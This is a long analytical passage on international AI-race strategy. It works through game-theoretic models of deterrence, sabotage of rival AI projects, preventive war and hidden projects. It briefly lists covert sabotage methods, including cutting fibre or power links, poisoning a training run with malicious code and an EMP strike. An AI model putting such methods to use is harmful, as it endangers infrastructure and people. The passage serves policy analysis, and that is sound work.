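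Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. But Fearon argues for limits on the powers we attribute to AI, because if we assume it could have any power that the laws of physics allow, then no defence is possible and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere.

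Fearon's argument is stronger on nuclear weapons, because a state doesn't need many surviving warheads to deter an invasion. Delaney, who sets out the case for a decisive advantage, also thinks an attempt to disable an arsenal would probably leave some warheads, perhaps dozens, ready for retaliation. But a government can find sabotage worthwhile without being sure that Fearon is wrong. With a 25 per cent chance of a shift of 0.4 and otherwise no shift, the expected shift is 0.1, and sabotage is still worth about 0.9 pies.

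The other uncertainty is how far ahead the leading state would be. Wildeford and Delaney observe that China stayed only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and that it could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could make even that short lead decisive.

A lead measured in months matters more when AI improves faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks models could complete with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here is the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models on METR's new, harder tasks. At that pace, a state with a six-month lead would have models that could complete tasks about three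 times as long. But being able to complete these tasks is far from having military power. Fearon stresses that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, suppliers and trained units, and each requires thousands of decisions by people who may disagree.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who wants the United States to race because superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage must also expect the race to raise the risk of a great-power war. An advantage large enough to justify racing is large enough to justify sabotage by the lagging state.

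### Does the loser of the race get a second strike?

Fearon's loser keeps its nuclear weapons and much of its power. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the loser keeps almost nothing. The model, which dates from December 2025, describes two states racing to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs the first state I. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the follower gets a share f of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each state suffers a catastrophe that costs it R. The expected payoffs are

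leader: (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)R − I

follower: fπV − (1 − π)R.

The catastrophe reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Each state prefers to lead if

V > I / [(1 − 2f)π],

but it expects to gain from deployment, compared with a world in which nobody deploys, only if

V > [I + (1 − π)R] / [(1 − f)π].

Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". In this range, each state rushes to deploy an AGI even though it expects to end up worse off, because it expects to be even worse off if its rival deploys first.

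If the deployment cost is 1, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe causes each state a loss of 20, and the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI, then the states race once the AGI is worth more than 2. Deployment has a positive expected value only above 22. At a value of 10, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 10. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead, deployment has a positive expected value only above 202, but the states still start racing at 2. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring either state from racing.

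Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back from attacking keeps the status quo because its ability to strike back protects it. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less tempting it is to start one. Tan says the AGI race has no credible threat of a second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain.

That conclusion comes from assuming that f is close to zero, which Fearon disputes. Modest increases in f do not eliminate the suicide region, however. If the follower gets a third of the value, the states start racing at 6, but deployment is worthwhile only above 33. In this example, the region disappears only when the follower gets about 48 per cent. A surviving nuclear arsenal might protect a state's territory and government without giving it nearly half of the value of AGI, so the states might keep racing even if Fearon is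 right about conquest.

In the model, the states also cannot sabotage each other, so it is a poor test of MAIM. Sabotage comes before a rival has won, whereas a second strike would come after, so a state that expected to have no second strike would have even more reason to act early. We can extend Tan's example by letting each side stop the other's deployment with probability s without reducing its own payoff. If the follower gets nothing, racing then begins at 2/(1 − s), which is 5 when sabotage works 60 per cent of the time and 20 when it works 90 per cent. The threat restrains the race because it makes the prize less likely, but the size of the catastrophe still has no effect.

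Tan also assumes that the race is already under way, so a state that waits lets its rival deploy. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice states make before a race starts. By Tan's account, it finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AGI would outweigh the gain from being first. Once a race has begun, a lagging state that is nearly ready has an alternative to sabotage. Tan warns that it might deploy its own unsafe system in self-defence if it learned that its rival was about to succeed.

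### Hundreds of targets

Several critics doubt that the lagging state could carry out its threat. In a 2025 commentary on the original MAIM proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected mainly that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

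Sabotage need not reach that far, however. A saboteur only has to stop the project that is about to succeed, which may depend on a few huge data centres and, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress, on a fragile supply of chips. Saboteurs also have quieter methods than missiles. Delaney's examples include hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage connections to the power grid. A rival might also insert malicious code into a training run, or merely announce that it had. The owner might then be afraid to use the resulting model for military purposes, and would lose much of the advantage it had hoped for.

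The objection therefore fails for covert sabotage of one concentrated project, but it holds for a campaign of air strikes on a whole industry. It also grows stronger as more sites become able to take over an interrupted training run. Delaney's list of methods gives some support to Mazarr's point, because the method most likely to set back an entire country's AI development by years is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics over a wide area.

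### No clear moment to act

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. AI development has no equally clear signal, so the leading state could advance in steps too small to seem worth a crisis. Strategists call this salami slicing, and the credibility condition shows why it might work. If a shift of 0.4 arrives in eight steps of 0.05, stopping any one step is worth less than half a pie. A lagging state that judged each step separately would not give up half a pie to sabotage any of them, although it would give up a whole pie to prevent the full shift. To avoid this, it would have to treat an early step as the start of the full shift.

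Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a clear enough line. Delaney finds this line fuzzy because automation can increase gradually. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of a self-reinforcing process were arguably already visible, since AI coding agents had become crucial to building AI. A government that waited for research to become fully autonomous might act too late, but one that objected to every coding agent would have to sabotage almost the whole industry.

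Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that NATO has never specified what would lead it to shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is still cautious. These are good examples, but both concern acts that are already hostile, whereas training an AI model is ordinary business. Most people would consider a missile strike on a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the danger, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until norms change, a vague threat to sabotage AI training is harder to believe than a vague threat to retaliate against an attack.

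Doubt about a rival's progress has a similar effect. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. If the lagging state thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that a project would bring a shift of 0.4, sabotage with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 1.1 pies to it, rather than the 3.6 it would be worth if the shift were certain. In their commentary, Mazarr and his colleagues also feared the opposite mistake, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with growing suspicion and misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such dangers exist with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their policy, but it doesn't make the threat more credible.

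### Retaliation

The most serious objection is that fear of retaliation might deter the lagging state from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be even more dangerous for the attacker. China's leaders might therefore risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The leading state could increase this fear by threatening massive retaliation.

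The saboteur's own AI projects would be an obvious target too, because MAIM leaves every side's data centres open to attack. A state with a strong AI industry would lose the most. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke the United States to escalate if it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. But he thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own development in return for an American slowdown, which would make a settlement easier to accept.

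Hendrycks and Khoja have two answers. First, they regard a bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression, so they see sabotage as self-defence and expect other countries to come to agree. Second, they say sabotage can stay anonymous. Anonymity does reduce the risk of retaliation, which lowers K and makes the threat more credible. But their escalation ladder is meant to show the leading state that a particular rival is alarmed and will go further, and an anonymous attack can't do that. A lagging state that signals more clearly also exposes itself more to punishment.

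The paper's example of the American generals also weakens its argument. If an ambiguous nuclear threat has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, the same threat may keep them from attacking data centres, especially if Washington treats data centres as critical infrastructure.

Fearon's auction suggests that the lagging state's threat might work. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may accept more risk than one defending a lead, and if the leading state knows this, it may decide not to retaliate. Delaney argues that the American public cares little about achieving dominance and a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. He also warns that giving in to sabotage might look weak, so hawks could prevail even if negotiation were wiser. The objection still holds, most strongly for open, violent attacks, and covert sabotage is the more believable threat.

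### Would China act?

Most of this debate treats the United States as the leading state and China as the lagging one, so whether the threat would be carried out depends largely on what Chinese leaders believe. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that they might have no interest in stopping American progress by force, and might prefer to let the Americans go first and then copy what works. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that AI based on large language models will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that experts there do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

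These are outsiders' accounts, and a government planning sabotage would have good reason to hide it. But if they are accurate, Chinese leaders expect a small D, and the threat is weak for now. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, has questioned whether powerful states would have the foresight to respond aggressively to a rival's race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, that military hackers prepare attacks on data centres even when the stakes are low, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert as American ones. This is a convincing argument that states would prepare for sabotage, but political leaders would have to order an attack, and they may still regard superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect.

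Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 42 per cent chance that China would carry out the threat, and including the third gives about 25 per cent for the whole sequence. He treats the three steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. He thinks that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

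China has a reason to wait, because it can hope that its own AI industry will catch up. Delaney suggests that Russia, which has no such hope, may have more reason to attack. Russia also has less of an AI industry to lose to retaliation.

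## What happens when sabotage is used as well as threatened?

A lagging state may carry out its threat of sabotage and still not stop the leading state from building. In the baseline example, this happens over a wide range of sabotage effectiveness, and the leading state keeps building while the lagging state keeps sabotaging. This may be a tolerable substitute for war, depending on what it costs and how it changes the leading state's plans.

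### Limited force instead of war

Scholars and policymakers have often seen low-level military operations as destabilising, because a misstep could lead to war. The political scientist Peter Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, showed that such operations can also prevent a war. Hassling is his term for using limited force to reduce how much power a rival is about to gain, so that bargaining can continue. His cases include Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014, so the term covers far more than sabotage.

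In the model in *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), the leading state first chooses how large a power shift to pursue. The lagging state sees this choice and then starts a war at today's odds, accepts the shift, or hassles the leading state to shrink it. If the lagging state does not start a war, it offers a division of the pie, and the leading state either accepts or fights with the strength it has after any hassling. The leading state accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as a war. A smaller shift makes war worth less to the leading state, so it ends up with a smaller share.

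In the earlier examples sabotage either stopped the project or failed. Here it always removes part of the shift, and each further cut costs more than the last. Cutting the shift by h costs the lagging state h²/F, where F measures how good it is at sabotage. Since every unit cut from the shift is a unit of pie kept, its best choice is h = F/2. That costs F/4 and leaves it F/4 better off than if it had simply accepted. Without sabotage, the lagging state would fight over any shift larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. With it, the largest shift that it will put up with is

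combined costs of war + F/4.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war and loses 0.1 of a single pie by fighting, so that war is worth 0.4 to each, as in the baseline example. The lagging state would then fight over any shift above 0.2. If F is 0.4, it tolerates shifts up to 0.3. The table shows what happens when the leading state pursues a shift of 0.25.

| Outcome | Leading state gets | Lagging state gets | Total |
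|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging state starts a war | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Lagging state accepts the whole shift | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Lagging state cuts the shift to 0.05 by sabotage | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Both keep an agreement to limit the shift to 0.1, with no sabotage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If sabotage were impossible, the lagging state would choose war over acceptance, and each state would end with 0.40. With sabotage, each gets 0.45, and neither has to trust a promise, because the lagging state has weakened its rival before they bargain.

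An agreement would be better still, but both states would have reason to break it. The leading state could claim more by building beyond the limit. The lagging state would gain by sabotaging even the permitted shift of 0.1, since it would give up 0.025 to regain 0.1. Enforcement would therefore have to restrain both states. The leading state could not end the sabotage by holding back on its own.

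### Paying for peace in instalments

Successful deterrence takes few resources, because each side only has to stay prepared. But since the sabotage is never carried out, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

When sabotage must be repeated in every period to keep the odds of winning a war equal, the two states can still find a division that both prefer to war. This requires that building, sabotage and repairs together use up less of each period's pie than war would destroy. In the baseline example, that limit is a fifth of the pie. Great powers could probably stay well below it, because AI data centres are a small part of what they dispute.

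The risk of escalation also accumulates with each round of sabotage. In Schram's 2020 model, sabotage never turns into war by accident, so the model omits this risk. If each round had a 2 per cent chance of setting off a war, the chance of war over twenty rounds would be about one in three. A government might reasonably accept the risk of one attack on a rival's data centres but reject a policy that required one every year.

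*Hassling as Money Burning* argues that continuing a low-level conflict can help prevent a major war. States might like to end the low-level conflict for good, but doing so could lead the declining state to start a preventive war, because the rising state cannot offer it enough before growing stronger. If the low-level conflict would continue after a major war, winning that war is worth less, so the declining state has less reason to attack.

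In the baseline example, money burning through a simmering conflict can prevent wars that are only just worth fighting. With a power shift of 0.3, just above the war threshold, war is worth 8 pies to the lagging state and waiting is worth 7.84. If a simmering conflict consumes 4 per cent of every pie, in peace and after a war, whoever wins, then war is worth 7.60 and waiting 7.65, so the lagging state waits. Waiting loses less value because the conflict also reduces what the leading state could later take by force. For a shift of 0.4, however, the conflict would have to consume nearly 24 per cent of every pie to prevent war, which is more than war itself would destroy.

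It also doesn't fit AI sabotage well, because it requires a conflict that the winner of a war could not end. Hackers who kept attacking the victor's data centres from hiding would qualify, but an operation against a single training run would not, because it ends with the run.

### How better sabotage can backfire

In the example above, the lagging state would have tolerated a shift of 0.3, but the leading state pursued only 0.25. It might do this if it didn't know how good its rival was at sabotage and wanted to avoid war either way. A rival that was worse at sabotage would go to war over a smaller shift, because it couldn't rely on sabotage as a less damaging alternative.

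Schram builds his 2020 model around this uncertainty. Part of a state's ability to sabotage is public, because rivals have seen its past operations, exercises and announced weapons. The leading state has to guess at the private part, such as whether the saboteur has an undisclosed cyberweapon and would be willing to use it. Schram finds that improving the public part can leave the saboteur worse off in two ways.

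A state becomes more predictable when it is known to be good at sabotage. Doubt about its abilities had protected it, because the leading state could not rule out that it was bad at sabotage and would have to go to war instead. Once everyone can see that the state is good at sabotage even at the low end of its possible abilities, the leading state has less reason for caution and pursues a larger shift.

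The leading state also becomes bolder. It can always pursue a shift that only a capable saboteur would tolerate, and accept a war if its rival turns out to be less capable. When public improvements help the capable saboteur most, they raise the reward for this gamble without changing the risk.

The table gives a numerical example of each mechanism, using Schram's formulas with the odds and war costs above. The leading state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it faces a less capable rival in the predictability example, and a 20 per cent chance in the emboldening example.

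| | Predictability: before improvement | Predictability: after | Emboldening: before improvement | Emboldening: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F of the less capable saboteur | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| F of the more capable saboteur | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Largest shift the less capable one tolerates | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Largest shift the more capable one tolerates | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
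| Shift the leading state pursues | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| What the more capable saboteur gets | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.425 | 0.40 |
| What the less capable saboteur gets | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the predictability example, both kinds of saboteur have improved, yet the more capable one loses 0.03 and the less capable one gains nothing. The two are now so similar that the leading state no longer gives up much by catering to the less capable one.

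In the emboldening example, playing safe is at first slightly better for the leading state, with an expected value of 0.51 compared with 0.50 for gambling. After the improvement, playing safe is worth 0.44 and gambling 0.46, so the state gambles, and a fifth of the time it meets a rival that fights.

The leading state's expected payoff falls in both examples, from 0.50 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.46. Schram proves that this kind of failure always leaves the two sides with less in total, because sabotage or war uses up more of the pie.

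### Evidence from the Cold War

Schram uses the emboldening mechanism to explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out before the American invasion of 2003. He illustrates predictability with the "stability-instability paradox", the observation that nuclear deadlock between the United States and the Soviet Union left them free to compete violently at lower levels. He argues that deadlock alone was not enough. The two countries had also become good at covert operations, so each could expect a limited response to a grab for influence. For example, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States armed the rebels but did not put its nuclear forces on alert.

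This reading is plausible, but the history also fits other explanations. Both superpowers might have competed just as hard in poorer countries if their spies had been less skilled, because nuclear war over Afghanistan would have been absurd anyway. Schram concedes that nobody can know how Saddam would have behaved if America had been worse at limited strikes.

### What this means for building up the means of sabotage

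If a government fears a rival's AI project and responds by recruiting more hackers and preparing more ways to cut power to data centres, Schram's results give it reason to consider what the rival will learn from the build-up. In his model, improvements never hurt the saboteur if they are private or if they also raise what the state would get from a war. He warns, though, that leaks and espionage can make private improvements public. A tool for disabling air defences would be useful for both sabotage and war, but one that corrupts training data would help very little in a war, so a public programme to develop it could backfire.

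This creates a difficulty for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to understand the escalation ladder in advance, whereas in Schram's model the leading state's doubt about the response helps restrain it. If the ladder clearly puts cyberattacks first and war last, a leading state knows that the early stages of its project risk only cyberattacks. Clarity may still be worthwhile because it lowers the chance of a war by mistake. Also, in the predictability case, the lagging state loses part of its share but nobody fights, which someone who cared only about peace might accept.

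In the model, better sabotage does harm by making war a less likely response, so the harm depends on how much the leading state fears war. If its leaders already think that no nuclear power would go to war over a data centre, that fear is low to begin with, and a lagging state that would never fight gains from every improvement in its ability to sabotage. The warning therefore applies most to a lagging state whose threat of war is believable. Schram also allows that sabotage that reliably destroyed a project at almost no cost could discourage a rival from starting one, though he cautions that rivals might accept huge losses or find countermeasures.

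*Putting Yourself Out There*, by Schram and Yoder, gives a more favourable view of limited force. It studies a rising state with private aims, whereas the 2020 model studied a saboteur with private abilities. It finds that when the declining state can respond with limited measures, war does not occur, and the rising state can show that its aims are compatible with its rival's by taking less than it could. For AI, this would mean that a leading state could earn some trust by staying below the level that would provoke sabotage. The two results are compatible because having some option short of war helps the lagging state avoid a bad choice between fighting and giving in, while advertising a better option can lead its rival to push further.

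Options short of war also make it harder to tell which states are dangerous. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) gives an example with two possible defenders. The weaker would get 0.1 from war and 0.05 from limited force, so it fights. The stronger would get 0.2 from war but 0.3 from limited force, so it uses limited force. If neither could use limited force, both would fight. The paper's general result is that a stronger army makes war more likely only if it adds little or nothing to the ability to act short of war. A lagging state with excellent hackers may therefore be less likely to start a war over AI than a weaker one without them.

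### Sabotage as the normal policy

Sabotage can be a better outcome than war, as Schram finds, but it looks much worse than cooperation. Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

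Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each side then does better by sabotaging whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the rival sabotages. This result depends on the benefits of sabotage outweighing its drawbacks, and it would not hold for a state that feared heavy retaliation.

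Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

In the standard theory, repetition can rescue cooperation, so it is odd that it makes things worse here. A state that expects to meet its rival again has a reason not to cheat today. With the numbers above, if each side threatens to sabotage for ever after a single betrayal, cooperation can last as long as both value the next round more than half as much as this one. Wonder weapons may explain the difference. A state that sabotages a trusting rival might also win a one-off prize. At the baseline discount factor of 0.95, betrayal is worthwhile if that prize exceeds 18, which is only what each side gets from six rounds of cooperation. A decisive weapon might easily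 be worth more, and its owner might not have to fear later punishment.

Mazarr points out that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. The builder therefore has a reason to finish quickly and the saboteur has a reason to strike early, which leaves less time for restraint. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

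Shared catastrophic risk is the one addition in Root's paper that favours cooperation. If misuse, loss of control or the spread of dangerous systems threatens both countries, they might have reason to agree on measures against proliferation. Suppose this risk lowers each side's payoff by 2 unless both cooperate. A lone saboteur then gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so neither side wants to sabotage first. But if the other side is already sabotaging, a state gets 0 by joining in and −1 by holding back. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and the states reach cooperation only if each is confident that the other will cooperate too. Tan's race has no such cooperative outcome, because a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy anyway.

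Players in a simulated race have sometimes gone beyond sabotage. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams represent governments and AI companies. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. This is weak evidence about what leaders would do, because people take risks in a game that they would not take in office, but it shows that intelligent players who know the scenario do not always stop at limited force.

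### The jackpot objection

Some critics argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage may well fail, and often it only delays a project, while the prize of superintelligence could be almost limitless. According to this objection, nicknamed the "jackpot jinx", the prize makes both an all-out bid for superintelligence and an attack on a rival's project better than restraint. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the same idea of a "suicide region" as Tan to argue that the logic of mutual destruction gives way to an incentive to pre-empt.

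The objection is wrong as a statement about game theory. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The players may have to choose at random. Root's one-shot game has an equilibrium in which both sides sabotage, and the baseline example also has one in the range where the leading state builds and the lagging state sabotages. The critics must mean that these equilibria are bad.

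Assuming an infinite prize also leads to an implausible conclusion. The slightest chance of winning would justify any sacrifice, including a nuclear war, so nuclear deterrence would fail too. A very large but finite prize is a more serious problem. By the earlier formula, if the prize is worth a hundred times the project's cost, sabotage deters the leading state only when it works more than 99 per cent of the time, which no one should expect of a campaign against a well-defended project.

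But the lagging state also has more to lose, so a larger payoff makes both the project harder to deter and the threat of sabotage more credible. If sabotage works often enough that the lagging state prefers it to war, the result is the contest in Schram's model, with larger projects and more violent attacks on them. If it does not, the lagging state must again choose between accepting the shift and starting a preventive war.

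## Does hiding an AI project bring the danger of war back?

In the bargaining model, neither state chooses to cause the power shift, and both know its size in advance. But a leading state chooses whether to build advanced AI, and it may be able to hide its choice. Debs and Monteiro (2014) added this choice to the theory of preventive war in *Known Unknowns*. They found that if a rival can see an investment in power, and the investment takes time to produce results, the threat of attack deters the investment and peace holds, however large the shift would be. If the leading state can hide the investment, it has reason to finish before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack on weak evidence, sometimes hitting a state that has made no such investment.

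### Where sudden shifts come from

Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a government's decision to invest in military power rather than from economic growth. Earlier theorists thought growth could shift power fast and far enough to cause a preventive war.

The political scientist Matthew Kocher gives two examples in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. The Japanese and German economies gained rapidly on the American one in the 1980s, but neither country chose to build a powerful military, and the United States never considered them a security threat. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed the relationship between the two countries.

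Advanced AI resembles both cases. Like a nuclear programme, it is a deliberate investment that might bring a sudden gain in power. But companies fund most of it to earn money from customers, and from the outside it looks much like ordinary economic growth.

### Why a visible project need not cause a war

Debs and Monteiro's basic model has two periods. In the first, the leading state decides whether to invest in a new capability, which would arrive only in the second. If it invests, the lagging state gets clear evidence of this with probability q, the detection probability. If it does not invest, the lagging state gets none. The lagging state then either attacks, which stops the capability from arriving, or offers a division of the pie.

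Write G for what the leading state would gain from the capability, k for its price, and C for what a war would destroy. If G is smaller than k, the leading state does not bother to invest. If G is larger than k but smaller than C, the lagging state would rather lose G than fight, so the leading state builds and its rival puts up with it. The danger lies where G is larger than both. A lagging state that sees the project will then attack, so the leading state gains only if the project escapes notice. It holds back when

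(1 − q)G ≤ k.

If the lagging state sees everything, q is 1 and the left side is zero. The condition then holds for a gain of any size, and the threat of attack keeps the peace without the attack having to happen.

Kocher considers this important news for the field, because commitment problems had been the standard explanation of preventive war. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the leading state cannot avoid growing, so it can only promise how it will behave later. Debs and Monteiro's model lets the leading state refrain from building, and the lagging state can check that it has done so while the odds are still even, so it does not have to trust a promise.

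To deter an investment, a rival must be able to see it and have time to attack before it pays off. Kocher thought the United States could deter China from building a navy with global reach, because others would see the ships and the investment would take decades to pay off. MAIM needs the same two conditions, which AI projects meet much less clearly.

Secrecy also matters only if the lagging state would act on what it saw. If China's leaders expect only a small shift in power, or fear American retaliation more than American dominance, then G is below C and American companies can build openly.

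### When the lagging state might miss the project

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens when detection is unreliable. Suppose a hidden AI project would transfer 40 units of value from the lagging state to the leading one, which would spend 2 units building it. A strike by the lagging state always stops the project. The lagging state loses 10 units by striking, including losses from any retaliation it expects, and the leading state loses 10 units whether or not it had a project.

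If the lagging state strikes only when it detects a project, building is worth

40(1 − q) − 10q − 2 = 38 − 50q

to the leading state. At a detection probability of 0.76 or more, this is zero or less. The leading state does not build, its rival has no reason to suspect it, and nobody strikes.

Debs and Monteiro's own model has no separate penalty for being struck. Without the 10 units of damage, q would have to reach 0.95. This is a problem for MAIM because the quietest forms of sabotage do little harm beyond stopping the project. The less harm the response does, the more reliably the lagging state has to detect the project.

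Now let q be 0.5. If the lagging state never struck without evidence, building would be worth 13 to the leading state, so it would always build. But then a lagging state that saw nothing would assume it had missed a project, and would strike. If the lagging state always struck, the leading state would not build, to save the cost of a project, and there would be nothing to strike. So neither state can settle on a fixed plan that its rival can predict.

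In the equilibrium, the leading state builds 40 per cent of the time. Half of all projects escape notice, so a lagging state that sees nothing still faces a 25 per cent chance that one exists. Striking spares it an expected loss of a quarter of 40, which equals what it loses by striking. It strikes about 87 per cent of the time when it sees nothing, which makes building and not building equally good for the leading state. The percentages describe how unsure each government has to leave the other, though governments do not make such decisions at random.

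The lagging state hits an innocent rival about half the time (0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52). Fewer than 3 per cent of cases end with a finished secret project.

| Detection probability q | How often the leading state builds | How often the lagging state strikes when it sees nothing | Overall chance of a strike | Chance of a strike on an innocent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 93% | 93% | 64% |
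| 0.5 | 40% | 87% | 89% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 60% | 75% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 57% | 20% | 54% | 9% |
| 0.76 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the online appendix to their paper, Debs and Monteiro prove that better evidence makes war less likely and lowers the share of wars that are mistaken. Both results hold in the example, but below the threshold the leading state builds more often as detection improves. A rival that usually detects projects is reassured when it detects none, which makes a hidden project more attractive. Most of the benefit of transparency comes when detection reaches the threshold. At a detection probability of 0.75, a strike is still more likely than not, while at 0.76 the rival never strikes.

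Secrecy hurts the leading state too. At a detection probability of 0.5, it expects to lose 8.7 and its rival 10, whereas both would lose nothing at 0.76. The leading state would therefore prefer to give up its ability to hide. But it cannot do this by announcing that it has no secret project, because a state that had one would make the same announcement. This is another form of the commitment problem, in which the leading state cannot bind itself to stay out of a race that its rival cannot watch, just as it could not bind itself to use its future power gently.

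### Why better attacks produce more mistakes

Debs and Monteiro find, counterintuitively, that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

This result comes from a longer version of the model, where an attack prevents the target from arming for several periods. The longer the delay, the more years of safety the lagging state gets for the same losses, so it will attack on weaker suspicion. The leading state knows this and builds less often. But the lagging state attacks without evidence just as often as before, because that rate depends on how tempting a secret project is to the leading state, not on what the lagging state loses by attacking. A larger share of those attacks therefore hit a state that has no secret project.

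In the example, doubling the safety that the lagging state gains from an attack has the same effect as halving its loss from the attack, from 10 to 5. At a detection probability of 0.5, the leading state then builds 22 per cent of the time instead of 40, while the lagging state still strikes 87 per cent of the time when it detects no project. The share of strikes that hit the leading state when it is not building rises from 58 to 76 per cent.

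This goes further if sabotage lowers the lagging state's payoff by only 1 and harms nothing except a secret project. The leading state then builds about 5 per cent of the time, while the lagging state sabotages 90 per cent of the time without evidence. The lagging state would be using the tools on the lowest rungs of MAIM's ladder almost constantly against a rival that was usually innocent. That may be tolerable if the damage is so slight, but sabotaging a working data centre would usually disrupt ordinary business too.

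States that face each other year after year might try to do better through a deal. The lagging state could offer its rival trade or concessions elsewhere in return for holding back, and attack if it caught the rival cheating. Debs and Monteiro find that this works only sometimes. The offer has to be worth more to the leading state than building in secret, but the lagging state may prefer an attack that sets its rival back for years, because it would then not have to make the offer. In the example, a leading state whose rival strikes only on evidence gains 13 from building, and it will not hold back for less. The lagging state loses only 10 from a blind strike, so it would rather strike than offer 13. Patience doesn't guarantee a deal either, because a patient leading state also puts a higher value on the power it would give up, and asks for more.

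### What outsiders can see

Where an AI project falls between the safe and dangerous ends of the table depends on what the lagging state can see. The hardware is fairly visible. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. It has a distinctive heat signature, and satellites can detect the power lines that feed it. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

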